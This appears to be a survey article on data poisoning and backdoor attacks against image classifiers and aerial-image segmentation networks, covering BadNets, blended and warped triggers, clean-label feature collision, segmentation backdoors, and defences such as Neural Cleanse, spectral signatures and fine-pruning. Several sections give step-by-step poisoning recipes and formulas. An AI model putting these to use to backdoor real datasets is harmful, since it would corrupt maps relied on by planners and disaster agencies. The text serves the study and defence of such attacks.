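# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on segmentation models for aerial images, and defences based on robust features

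## How aerial images are segmented and how training data can be tampered with

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or building, to every pixel of an image. Applied to pictures from aircraft, drones and satellites, it produces maps that urban planners, disaster agencies and armed forces use. The models are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, which are expensive because a person has to mark out the roofs, roads and trees in each image. Developers therefore often rely on images, annotations or partly trained networks from strangers, who can alter this material so that the finished model fails. Research on such attacks began in 2017 with BadNets, which dealt with networks that give a single label to a whole image. It extended to segmentation in 2021 and to aerial segmentation in 2022. In 2023 two papers proposed network designs meant to withstand these attacks.

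### From image to label map

A digital image is a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns with a few numbers at each position, one for each band of light that the camera records. An ordinary photograph has red, green and blue bands; many aerial cameras also record near-infrared. For a task with $K$ classes, a segmentation model takes this grid and returns $K$ probabilities for each pixel. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, write the last step as

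$$y_{i,j} = \arg\max_{k} \; c_{i,j,k}$$

where $c_{i,j,k}$ is the probability that the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ belongs to class $k$. Each pixel receives its most probable class, and the output is a complete label map.

Each training image comes with a label mask, a grid of the same height and width that holds the correct class of each pixel. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which sums $-\log p$ over all pixels, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the class in the mask. Because each pixel's label adds its own term to the loss, an attacker can influence training by falsifying one corner of a mask and leaving the rest correct.

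Many segmentation networks consist of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes the image through layers of small filters and shrinks the grid several times, so that each remaining position summarises a larger patch of ground. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes such as a roof. The encoder's final grid holds much more information about what a patch contains than about where its borders run. The decoder enlarges this grid step by step to the original size, and skip connections copy the finer grids from the encoder to the decoder, which helps it redraw the borders. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* (2023), the paper behind one of the two defences, uses this design with VGG16, a network first built to classify whole images, as the encoder.

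Because of this shrinking and enlarging, the class a model assigns to a pixel depends on the pixel's surroundings as well as its colour. This helps the model tell a grey roof from a grey road, but it also lets an attacker change a pixel's class by altering other parts of the image. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, trained models in which a small picture on a wall or on the road changes the class assigned to cars elsewhere in the scene.

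Aerial images are usually too large to pass through a network whole. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, trained on random squares of 256 × 256 pixels cut from images of about 2500 × 1900. To segment a large image with a trained model, operators commonly label one tile at a time and join the results, often overlapping the tiles to avoid seams. The alternative is to shrink the image. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* reduced training images of 4096 × 2160 or 4000 × 3000 pixels to 1024 × 512 on one dataset. If an attacker hides a small pattern in the image, tiling keeps the pattern at full size but limits its influence to the tiles that contain it. Shrinking the image allows the pattern to affect labels anywhere in the scene, but makes the pattern smaller too. At the reduction above, a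 pattern 40 pixels wide becomes about 10 pixels wide.

Most of what researchers know about attacks on segmentation comes from street scenes. Both Zhang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues used the Cityscapes collection. Aerial images show the ground from above and the objects in them are small, as Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Aerial Image Segmentation via Noise Dispelling and Content Distilling*. An attack's success rate on street scenes therefore may not carry over to aerial images.

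Five aerial datasets recur in the experiments:

- Vaihingen consists of 33 aerial images of a German town at 9 cm per pixel, in near-infrared, red and green, 16 of them with full annotations in six classes.
- Zurich Summer consists of 20 images that the QuickBird satellite took over Zurich in August 2002, at 0.62 m per pixel, with eight classes from road to swimming pool.
- UAVid consists of 300 drone images of city scenes from a height of around 50 m, and its classes separate moving cars from parked ones.
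- UDD consists of 205 drone images of urban areas from 60 to 100 m, with classes such as facade, roof, road, vegetation and vehicle.
- Semantic Drone consists of photographs that a drone took from low altitude, looking down on houses and gardens.

These collections are small. Dräger and colleagues set aside five of the annotated Vaihingen images for testing, which left eleven for training. An attacker who alters just one of those eleven reaches a poisoning rate of 9% (the share of training images altered).

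### Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors

Papers on the security of aerial imagery often don't distinguish between three kinds of attack, which differ in when the attacker acts and which images the model then fails on.

An adversarial example is an altered input to a finished model. The attacker leaves the training data alone. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a review of the field, describe the attack as a search for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss the most:

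$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the fixed parameters of the model. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the change $\delta$ too faint for a person to notice. The attacker usually computes a new $\delta$ for each image by following the gradient of the loss, but some attacks find one $\delta$ that works on many images.

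In data poisoning, the attacker alters training images or their masks so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The simplest attacks aim to make the model worse at everything, so the damage appears even on ordinary, unaltered images. An owner with a trustworthy set of test images will see the accuracy fall.

A backdoor is harder to see. It is behaviour that the attacker plants during training, commonly by poisoning, and that appears only when the input carries a trigger: a pattern, an object or some other change to the image. Xu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a sum of three terms to minimise:

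$$\min_{\theta, t} \; R_b(\mathcal{D}_b - \mathcal{D}_p) + \lambda_a R_a(\mathcal{D}_p) + \lambda_p R_p(\mathcal{D}_p)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_b$ is the original training set, $\mathcal{D}_p$ the part of it that the attacker poisons, and $t$ the trigger. $R_b$ is the error rate on untouched images, $R_a$ the rate at which triggered images fail to produce the label the attacker wants, and $R_p$ the rate at which a detector recognises poisoned images as abnormal. The two $\lambda$ are weights. In a backdoor attack, the first term keeps the model accurate on untouched images so that its owner does not suspect anything. An attacker who only wanted to ruin the model would not need this term. Good accuracy on clean test images is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

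The victim, not the attacker, minimises the first two terms by training in the usual way on a set that contains both clean and poisoned pairs. The network learns normal segmentation from the clean pairs and the link between the trigger and the false label from the poisoned ones. The attacker still has to choose a trigger that the network learns easily and that people overlook.

In segmentation, the attacker also chooses which classes the model should mislabel and what it should label them as. The attack makes the model label pixels of the victim class as the target class. A one-to-one attack might make it label cars as road. An all-to-one attack makes it label every class as a single target class, such as road, and an all-to-all attack makes it label each class as a different, incorrect class.

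Confusing poisoning with adversarial examples has practical consequences. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* first correctly separates the two by the stage at which the attacker acts. It then illustrates poisoning with HFGNet, a segmentation network. HFGNet's pixel accuracy was 92.86% after training on clean samples and 12.58% "on the poisoning samples". That phrase could mean that the network learned from poisoned data and now fails on every image, or that it fails only on altered images. Any routine test would reveal the first failure, but the second could stay hidden for years, and a defence against one would not obviously work against the other.

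### Where an attacker can get in

According to Xu and colleagues, the danger arises because good masks for remote sensing images take so much time and labour to make that researchers may use datasets, or even trained models, from third parties.

Most of the segmentation studies assume an attacker who controls both the images and the masks, as anyone who publishes a dataset or hosts an altered copy of one does. Lan and colleagues assume the attacker is a data provider who changes only a small part of the dataset, so that the wrong labels do not attract attention, and who does not take part in training. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot access the victim's network. Their attacker collects similar images, trains a stand-in model on them and uses that model to design the trigger, hoping it will also work on the victim's network.

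*ConSeg* (2025) attributes the difficulty of backdooring segmentation models, compared with classifiers, to the need to change the labels of many pixels, typically all those of the victim class, instead of one label for the whole image. The attacker can still choose which objects to relabel. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) relabelled only the pixels of chosen objects and left the true classes everywhere else. Anyone who lays the mask over the image can still see that a car has been labelled as road, which gives the attacker a good reason to keep the poisoning rate low.

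A labelling contractor would be a weaker attacker. The contractor receives images and returns masks, so if the client trains on its own copies of the images, no pattern the contractor adds can reach the model. Bad masks can still lower the accuracy. They could also plant a backdoor if the trigger is something already present in some of the scenes. For example, a contractor might label buildings as low vegetation wherever a swimming pool lies next to them, so that the network learns the connection. Someone who supplies the raw images can add a pattern, but honest annotators will later draw correct masks. An attack that uses altered images with correct labels is called a clean-label attack.

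Downloaded weights give the attacker the most freedom. The attacker chooses the data, the loss and the poisoning rate when training the network, and the victim never receives the poisoned images, so cannot find them by inspecting their own dataset. Starting from somebody else's weights is routine. Lan and colleagues, for example, began with a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. However, the supplier of the weights does not control later training. A victim who keeps only the encoder, adds a new decoder and continues training on clean aerial images may weaken the backdoor, and the supplier may not know which classes the victim will use.

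Unlike poisoning for general damage, a backdoor also requires the attacker to get a trigger into the picture once the model is in use. The attacker can alter the image file on its way to the model or place an object where the camera will see it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a printed patch or a sticker, which is sensible on a street. In aerial images, the object's size must suit the camera's resolution. A trigger 20 pixels across would measure 1.8 m on the ground at the resolution of Vaihingen and 12.4 m at that of Zurich Summer, and an object that large would be hard to leave unnoticed.

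### Measuring accuracy and attack success

The experiments use four measures of accuracy, and a small example shows how they differ. A tile has 100 pixels, of which 60 are road and 40 are building. The model labels all the road pixels correctly but mislabels 10 of the building pixels as road.

| Measure | Road | Building | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy (PA): correct pixels divided by all pixels | | | 90/100 = 90% |
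| Mean pixel accuracy (mPA): correct pixels of a class divided by its true pixels, averaged over classes | 60/60 | 30/40 | 87.5% |
| Mean intersection over union (mIoU): overlap of predicted and true region divided by their union, averaged over classes | 60/70 | 30/40 | 80.4% |
| Mean F1 (mF1): harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over classes | 92.3% | 85.7% | 89.0% |

The 70 in the third row is the union for road, which consists of the 60 true road pixels and the 10 building pixels that the model labelled as road. For the last row, precision is the share of pixels predicted as a class that belong to that class (60/70 for road, 30/30 for building), and recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the model labelled correctly (60/60 for road, 30/40 for building).

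The same ten errors can give a score anywhere from 80% to 90% depending on the measure, so figures from papers that use different measures are not directly comparable. The gap between measures grows when a class is rare. Suppose a tile holds 58 pixels of road, 40 of building and 2 of car, and the model labels both car pixels as road. PA is 98%, but the IoU of the car class is zero, which pulls mIoU down to 66%. An attack that makes the model miss every car in an aerial image can therefore leave PA almost unchanged.

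*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* describes pixel accuracy (PA) as the proportion of correct pixels, but its formula, $(tp+tn)/(tp+tn+fp+fn)$, also counts true negatives, the pixels that the model rightly kept out of a class. The description and the formula agree when there are two classes. With six classes and ten errors in 100 pixels, applying the formula to each class and taking the average would give 96.7%, although only 90% of the pixels are correct.

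Definitions of attack success rate (ASR) vary even more. Suppose that the first tile carries a trigger and that the attacker wanted the model to label buildings as road. Dräger and colleagues define the ASR for segmentation as the percentage of misclassified pixels on the poisoned images, which gives 10 out of 100, or 10%. Lan and colleagues divide the number of victim pixels that received the target class by the total number of victim pixels, which gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. If the ten pixels had been labelled as trees, the first figure would still be 10%, but the second would be zero. The first measure equals 100% minus the PA on the triggered images, so it does not check whether the misclassified pixels received the class prescribed by the poisoned masks.

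Lan and colleagues report two mIoU scores alongside their ASR, one for the non-victim pixels of triggered images and one for clean images. A backdoor of the kind they describe should leave both nearly unchanged. If the first score drops sharply, the trigger is disrupting the segmentation of the whole image rather than changing one class into another.

By either definition, the errors in the tile do not prove that a backdoor exists, because flat grey roofs look like roads and a model that nobody has tampered with could confuse the same ten pixels. The ASR has to be compared with a baseline from such a clean model. Lan and colleagues found that a clean model tested on triggered street scenes labelled 0.13% of car pixels as road, so a high ASR in the same test is almost entirely due to the backdoor. Under the broader count the baseline is much higher, since a model that mislabels 15% of pixels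 on ordinary images has an ASR of about 15% before anyone has attacked it.

*Robust Feature-Guided Generative Adversarial Network for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation*, the May 2023 paper on the other defence, lists an ASR of exactly 0 for all eleven of its models when there is no attack. One of those models has a pixel accuracy of 81.65%, so its baseline ASR would be above 18% under the broader count. A zero is possible under the narrower count, but eleven zeros would be surprising for models that make ordinary mistakes, so they look more like placeholders than measurements.

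## BadNets and the first backdoors in image classifiers, 2017 to 2021

The attacks on aerial segmentation adapt methods that researchers first tried on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. The user tests the network on images the trainer has never seen and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer must therefore deliver a network that passes this test but still fails when the trainer chooses.

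One way would be to attach a second network that looks for the trigger and overrides the first when it finds it. But the user specifies the architecture, so the trainer can only choose the weights. Gu and colleagues got the same behaviour out of the unmodified network by changing its training data:

1. Pick a share of the training images at random and copy them.
2. Stamp the same small pattern on every copy.
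3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the clean training set and train on everything.

The last step is nearly ordinary training, though in some of the attacks Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and the number of images per training step before the training error converged. These adjustments require control of the training, which a dishonest trainer has but someone who only supplies data lacks.

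### Why ordinary training plants the backdoor

Write $B(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $c(y)$ for the label that the attacker gives to a stamped image whose true label is $y$. Gu and colleagues print only the usual single sum of losses over the training set. Separating the clean images from the stamped copies in that sum gives an objective with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_b} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_p} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(B(x)),\, c(y))$$

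Here $\mathcal{D}_b$ is the clean training set, and $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the set of images the attacker copied from it. The two sums correspond to the first two terms in Xu and colleagues' formula for the attacker's aim.

Each copied image appears twice in the training data with different labels, and the two versions differ only in the pattern. If the attacker adds 10 falsely labelled copies to every 100 clean images, a network that ignores the pattern can classify at most 100 of the 110 correctly, or 91%, so training favours using the pattern. The network could instead memorise each copy, but the pattern looks the same in all of them and always appears with the false label, which makes it much easier to learn than the shape of a handwritten 7.

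A backdoored network stays accurate on clean images because the trigger pattern hardly ever occurs in them. Gu and colleagues put their trigger for digits in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner was always dark. A filter that responds only to bright pixels there does nothing on a clean image, so the network can learn the backdoor without fitting the clean images less well. They found such filters in the first layer of their digit networks. They found none in the first layer of a traffic sign network, where the trigger appeared at various sizes and angles. However, three groups of neurons in that network's last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

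### Digits and traffic signs

The digit experiments used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network that was 99.5% accurate without any attack. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of making the network mislabel one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images stamped with the trigger. An all-to-all attack, which made the network label every digit as the next one up, failed on 0.56% of stamped images. The attack still worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training set.

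The traffic-sign experiment in BadNets used 8,612 American images and a network that finds signs in a scene and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The attacker's triggers were about the size of a Post-it note and were meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Clean signs, average accuracy | Clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limit |
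|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 88.3% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the backdoored networks would pass validation holds for average accuracy, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by as much as 12 points. A user who checked each class separately would have had reason to be suspicious. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this result comes from a single photograph.

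Another attack gave signs carrying the trigger a random wrong label. The backdoored network recognised 1.3% of signs with a yellow square, while a clean network recognised 82.0%. The clean network recognised 90.0% of signs without the square, so about eight percentage points of the loss come from the square itself rather than the backdoor.

The hardest test for the attacker was whether the backdoor would survive retraining on a new task. In this scenario, a user downloads a backdoored network trained on American signs, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs in five classes. The main analysis used a network trained with random wrong labels. Gu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the backdoor beforehand by multiplying the input weights of the three groups of trigger neurons by a factor $k$.

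| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Clean images | Images with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the backdoored network, $k = 20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| From the backdoored network, $k = 100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Without strengthening, the trigger lowered accuracy by 13 points but could not steer signs to a chosen Swedish class. The 25% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract is for $k = 20$, where accuracy on triggered images was 25 points below the honest network's. Clean accuracy at that setting was also four points below the honest network's, which a user might notice. The trigger neurons were in layers that the user did not retrain. Gu and colleagues did not test retraining every layer, so their result applies best to a victim who keeps a downloaded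 encoder fixed.

### Blending and warping the whole image

A yellow square is easy to see in a training image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole picture instead. They blended each image $x$ with a fixed image $k$ of the same size:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, a pixel of value 100 under a trigger pixel of value 200 becomes 120, and at $\alpha = 0.02$ it becomes 102. In the experiments, the trigger image $k$ was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training images, which somebody may inspect, and a stronger one later to activate the backdoor.

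Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the network nor the victim's training data and could only add images to that data. They attacked a face recognition network for 1,283 people, using a dataset of around 600,000 images. After they added 115 images blended with noise at $\alpha = 0.2$, the network identified 54% of triggered faces as the target person when the test images had the same blend, and 97% when $\alpha$ was 0.5 at test time. Its clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poison. With a cartoon image as the trigger, a much fainter training blend of $\alpha = 0.02$ was enough for 115 images to give 83% success at a test blend of 0.2.

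A trustworthy pretrained network may not protect the victim. Chen and colleagues poisoned only the data used to retrain the last layer of such a network. The cartoon trigger became harder to plant, needing 1,154 poisoned images for 93% success, but the noise trigger became easier and reached nearly 100% with 11.

Blending changes every pixel, so the attacker needs access to the image file. Chen and colleagues saw this as a practical limit and also tried glasses, which a person can wear, as a trigger. An attacker on the ground cannot blend a pattern over an entire aerial photograph.

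Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, added no new content to the image at all. They bent it slightly, on the theory that people are bad at noticing small geometric distortions and networks are good at it. The attacker creates one warping field, a list of small shifts for every pixel, and uses it for all images:

$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\mathrm{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s)\big)$$

The formula is applied from the inside out. The attacker first draws a random shift for each point of a coarse $k \times k$ grid and scales the shifts ($\psi$ and $s$) so that their average size is $s$. The attacker then interpolates them smoothly to all pixels ($\uparrow$) and clips any shift that would reach outside the image ($\phi$). Nguyen and Tran used $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, which makes the warp almost invisible.

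Nguyen and Tran's first networks had high success rates, but they responded to tiny pixel errors left by the warping instead of the bend itself. Neural Cleanse, which is explained below, detected them. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by changing the training mixture. About 10% of the images received the warp $M$ and the false label, 20% received $M$ plus random disturbances and kept their correct label, and the rest were unchanged. Because any warp leaves pixel errors, the network now had to recognise this particular warp.

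On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, the resulting network was 94.15% accurate on clean images and gave the false label to 99.55% of images with the trigger warp. It correctly classified 93.55% of images with other warps. Nguyen and Tran also asked 40 people to tell altered traffic signs from genuine ones. The participants, who knew how the attack worked, accepted 38.6% of the warped signs as genuine but only 8.7% of signs with a stamped patch. Guessing would have given 50%, so the warp was hard to see but sometimes detectable. The attacker in this study runs the training and so has more control than the attacker in Chen and colleagues' study.

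### Feature collision: poisoning with correct labels and no trigger

The stamped, blended and warped images in these experiments all carried false labels, so a reviewer who compares images with labels can catch them. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) poisoned networks with correctly labelled images and used no trigger. The attacker picks one test image in advance, such as a photograph of a fish, and tries to make the network classify that image as a dog.

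The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a dog, $b$, and alters it to solve

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $t$ is the photograph of the fish and $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final layer. The first term moves the picture close to the fish in these internal features. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog, with $\beta$ setting the balance. The result still looks like a dog, and an honest annotator labels it as one. During training the network has to put this picture on the dog side of its boundary between the classes. Since the fish lies right next to it in feature space, the boundary may shift far enough to take in the fish as well.

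The attacker never alters the photograph of the fish. The network misclassifies that photograph but labels other fish normally. The attacker gains control over only this one image, whereas a backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger. The attacker also needs the target image beforehand to compute $f(t)$. That is possible for a picture in a public archive, but someone who wants to hide a building from next month's satellite pass would have to hope that the new image closely resembles an old one.

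Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poisoned image per attack when the victim retrained just the last layer of a pretrained network to separate dogs from fish. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. They caution that this task was unusually favourable to the attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could accommodate any single image.

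Networks were much harder to attack when all their layers were retrained. A single poisoned image failed because retraining changed the early layers so that the network again represented the altered image like others of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 base images and blended each with the target at 30% opacity before optimising it. In a test with birds as targets and dogs as the base class, this succeeded about 60% of the time. The attack also required knowledge of the network's parameters. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, designed poisons for networks the attacker has not seen, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label poisoning to networks trained from random weights.

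### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to search a trained network for a backdoor. The defender needs the network and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the training data. For each label, the defender measures the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every image. If the network has a backdoor that leads to "airplane", a small patch is enough, whereas without one the defender would have to paint something like an airplane over much of each image.

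For a label $t$, the defender looks for a mask $m$, which says how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$ to write there:

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term pushes the network's output towards $t$ for every image. The second adds up the entries of the mask, so it penalises large patches. The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. *BELT* (2023) explains that the defender divides the gap between the smallest size and the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a size from the median. A result above 2 is taken to mean that a backdoor is more than 95% likely.

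Suppose ten labels give masks of size 12, 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55. The median is 49.5 and the median absolute deviation is 2.5, so the index for the smallest mask is 37.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 10. The defender would conclude that this mask's label is the attacker's target. To repair the network, the defender can stamp the reconstructed trigger on clean images, keep their correct labels and continue training. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes this step as unlearning the backdoor.

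Neural Cleanse looks for small static patches, which attackers soon stopped using. Nguyen and Tran's warped networks stayed below its detection threshold of 2 on all four of their datasets, and scored lower than clean networks on two of them. Wang, Mei and colleagues make the same point about triggers that change an image's style in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that its search can find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has poisoned. In a test on a more recent type of network, *DF-LoGiT* (2026) found that Neural Cleanse gave "pencil sharpener" an index of 3.05 when the backdoor led to a different label. Feature collision attacks have no trigger to reconstruct, as Zhu, Ning and colleagues note about attacks on single chosen samples.

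Making the network predict class $t$ for every image is a clear goal only if each image has one label. In segmentation, a one-to-one attack changes the labels of only the victim class's pixels, so a defender who searches for a patch that turns the whole scene into road is searching for a backdoor the attacker didn't plant. The defender could search each pair of victim and target classes separately, but for the six classes of the Vaihingen dataset this takes 30 searches instead of six.

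### Spectral signatures: removing outliers from the training set

A defender who has the training data can try to find the poisoned images and delete them. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of training images whose pixels lay farthest from the average image, but this caught none of the poisons in the two attacks they tested, which did not include the plain blend. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also found the signal in the pixels too weak, so they looked at the network's internal features. Because only the trigger predicts the false label, training tends to amplify it, and poisoned images become separated from clean ones in those features.

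Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all images with the same label and compute the feature vector $R(x_i)$ of each from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average vector $\hat{R}$ and find the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each image by $\tau_i = ((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender thinks possible.
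6. Repeat for every label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

If a label contains two groups of images with different averages, the direction of greatest variation tends to run from one group to the other, and the smaller group gets the high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this works when the squared distance between the averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group. The guarantee therefore requires a larger distance when the attacker poisons fewer images, about 11$\sigma$ at a share of 5% and about 24$\sigma$ at 1%. The method may still work in practice at smaller distances.

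On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of the images with one label, were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Tran and colleagues report that after removing suspected poisoned images and retraining, the network misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

The method fails when an attack makes poisoned images hard to distinguish from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the defence was given the class to inspect, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and could remove 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images. Nguyen and Tran saw no separation between clean and warped images either.

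The defence needs one label per image because its second step sorts images by label. This puts mislabelled images next to correctly labelled images of the target class, where they stand out. An aerial tile contains roads, roofs and trees, so it would belong in every group. The defender could sort the features of single pixels instead, but thousands of neighbouring pixels from one tile are nearly identical. The direction of greatest variation might then only separate one neighbourhood from another.

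### Fine-pruning: removing neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried to remove the backdoor without first finding the trigger. If some neurons respond only to the trigger, they should be inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer and removes the least active neurons first, stopping before accuracy on clean images falls too far. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network by training it further on clean images.

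Fine-pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Fine-tuning alone barely changes neurons that clean images never activate, so it can leave the backdoor in place. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it and trains the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use, but fine-tuning does alter those neurons. Fine-pruning eliminated most backdoors that aimed at a chosen label, even when the attacker had prepared for pruning. It was less effective against an untargeted attack on traffic signs, where it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared.

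Later tests of fine-pruning were less encouraging. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it made one of their traffic-sign networks lose accuracy rapidly. When Nguyen and Tran pruned networks they had backdoored with warped images, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack's success rate, so pruning enough to stop the attack would also have made the networks inaccurate on clean images.

Fine-pruning doesn't force a label or sort images by label, so it should carry over to segmentation more easily than the other two defences. However, its ranking of neurons relies on every useful neuron being active on a fair share of the clean data. This is reasonable when each image belongs to one class. With ten equally common classes, for example, a neuron for cars can respond to a tenth of the images. In aerial images, cars may cover only 2% of the pixels. A neuron that detects them is inactive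 almost everywhere, so its average activation could look like that of a backdoor neuron. Pruning it could remove cars from the segmentation map while barely reducing pixel accuracy.

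## The first backdoors in segmentation models, 2021 to 2024

A BadNets attacker falsifies one label per image. In segmentation, the label is a mask with an entry for every pixel, so the attacker must also choose how much of the mask to falsify. Li and colleagues published the first such attack in 2021 and tried both a crude version and a selective one.

The crude version copies BadNets closely. It gives every training image with the trigger the same mask, taken from a random road scene, and the trained network outputs that mask whenever the trigger appears, whatever the image shows. Anyone who overlays the output on the image will see that they don't match. Searching the training set for identical masks would also find all the poisoned images.

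The selective version is the fine-grained attack, which later papers call the hidden backdoor attack (HBA) or FGBA. It falsifies only the pixels of chosen classes. The attacker writes the changes as a matrix $A$ with one row and one column per class, where $A_{ij}=1$ means that pixels of class $i$ receive the label $j$. Each row contains a single 1. The new label of a pixel $p$ with true label $y_p$ is then

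$$\hat{y}_p = \arg\max_{k} A_{y_p,\,k}$$

For the classes road, building and car, in that order, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns cars into road and leaves roads and buildings as they are. An all-to-one attack has a full column of ones. Because cars stand in different places in different images, every poisoned mask is different, and everything in it apart from the cars is correct.

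### A black line and a wall as triggers

Li and colleagues attacked three segmentation networks (DeepLabv3, DenseASPP and DANet) trained on ADE20K, a collection of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. One trigger was a black line 8 pixels wide. The other was grass or a wall already present in some scenes, so the attacker changed only the masks. The poisoning rate was about 10%, or about 20% for the one-to-one attack, which made the networks label people as palm trees. The ranges below cover the three networks.

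| Attack | ASR, black line | ASR, object in the scene | ASR of clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same road mask for every image | 96.9–98.8% | 63.3–70.2% (grass) | 8.9–13.5% |
| Every class to wall | 99.2–99.8% | 50.9–71.6% (wall) | 14.8–16.8% |
| Person to palm | 77.9–83.2% | 71.9–76.1% (wall) | 0% |

The clean networks score about 15% in the second row because the ASR there counts every pixel labelled as wall, including real walls.

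With the black line as trigger, relabelling only the people as palms (the one-to-one attack) was harder than assigning the whole image to one class (the all-to-one attack). The all-to-one attack only requires the network to detect the trigger. The one-to-one attack also requires it to find the people, and a network that misses some people in ordinary images will miss them in triggered ones too. With the wall as trigger, the all-to-one attack was harder, possibly because many images with walls kept their correct masks in that attack. The one-to-one attack did not disrupt the labelling of the rest of the scene. With the black line, DeepLabv3 labelled 74.2% of pixels as the poisoned masks prescribed, close to its 73.6% pixel accuracy on clean images.

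With the black line as the trigger, pixel accuracy on clean images stayed within about one point of that of a network without a backdoor. The all-to-one attack triggered by a wall lowered accuracy by six to seven points, probably because walls are common and activated the backdoor in ordinary test images. The one-to-one attack lowered it by only about 1.4 points, presumably because a wall then changed only the predictions for people. An attacker who uses a natural object as the trigger therefore wants a rare one, but a rare object also appears in few training images.

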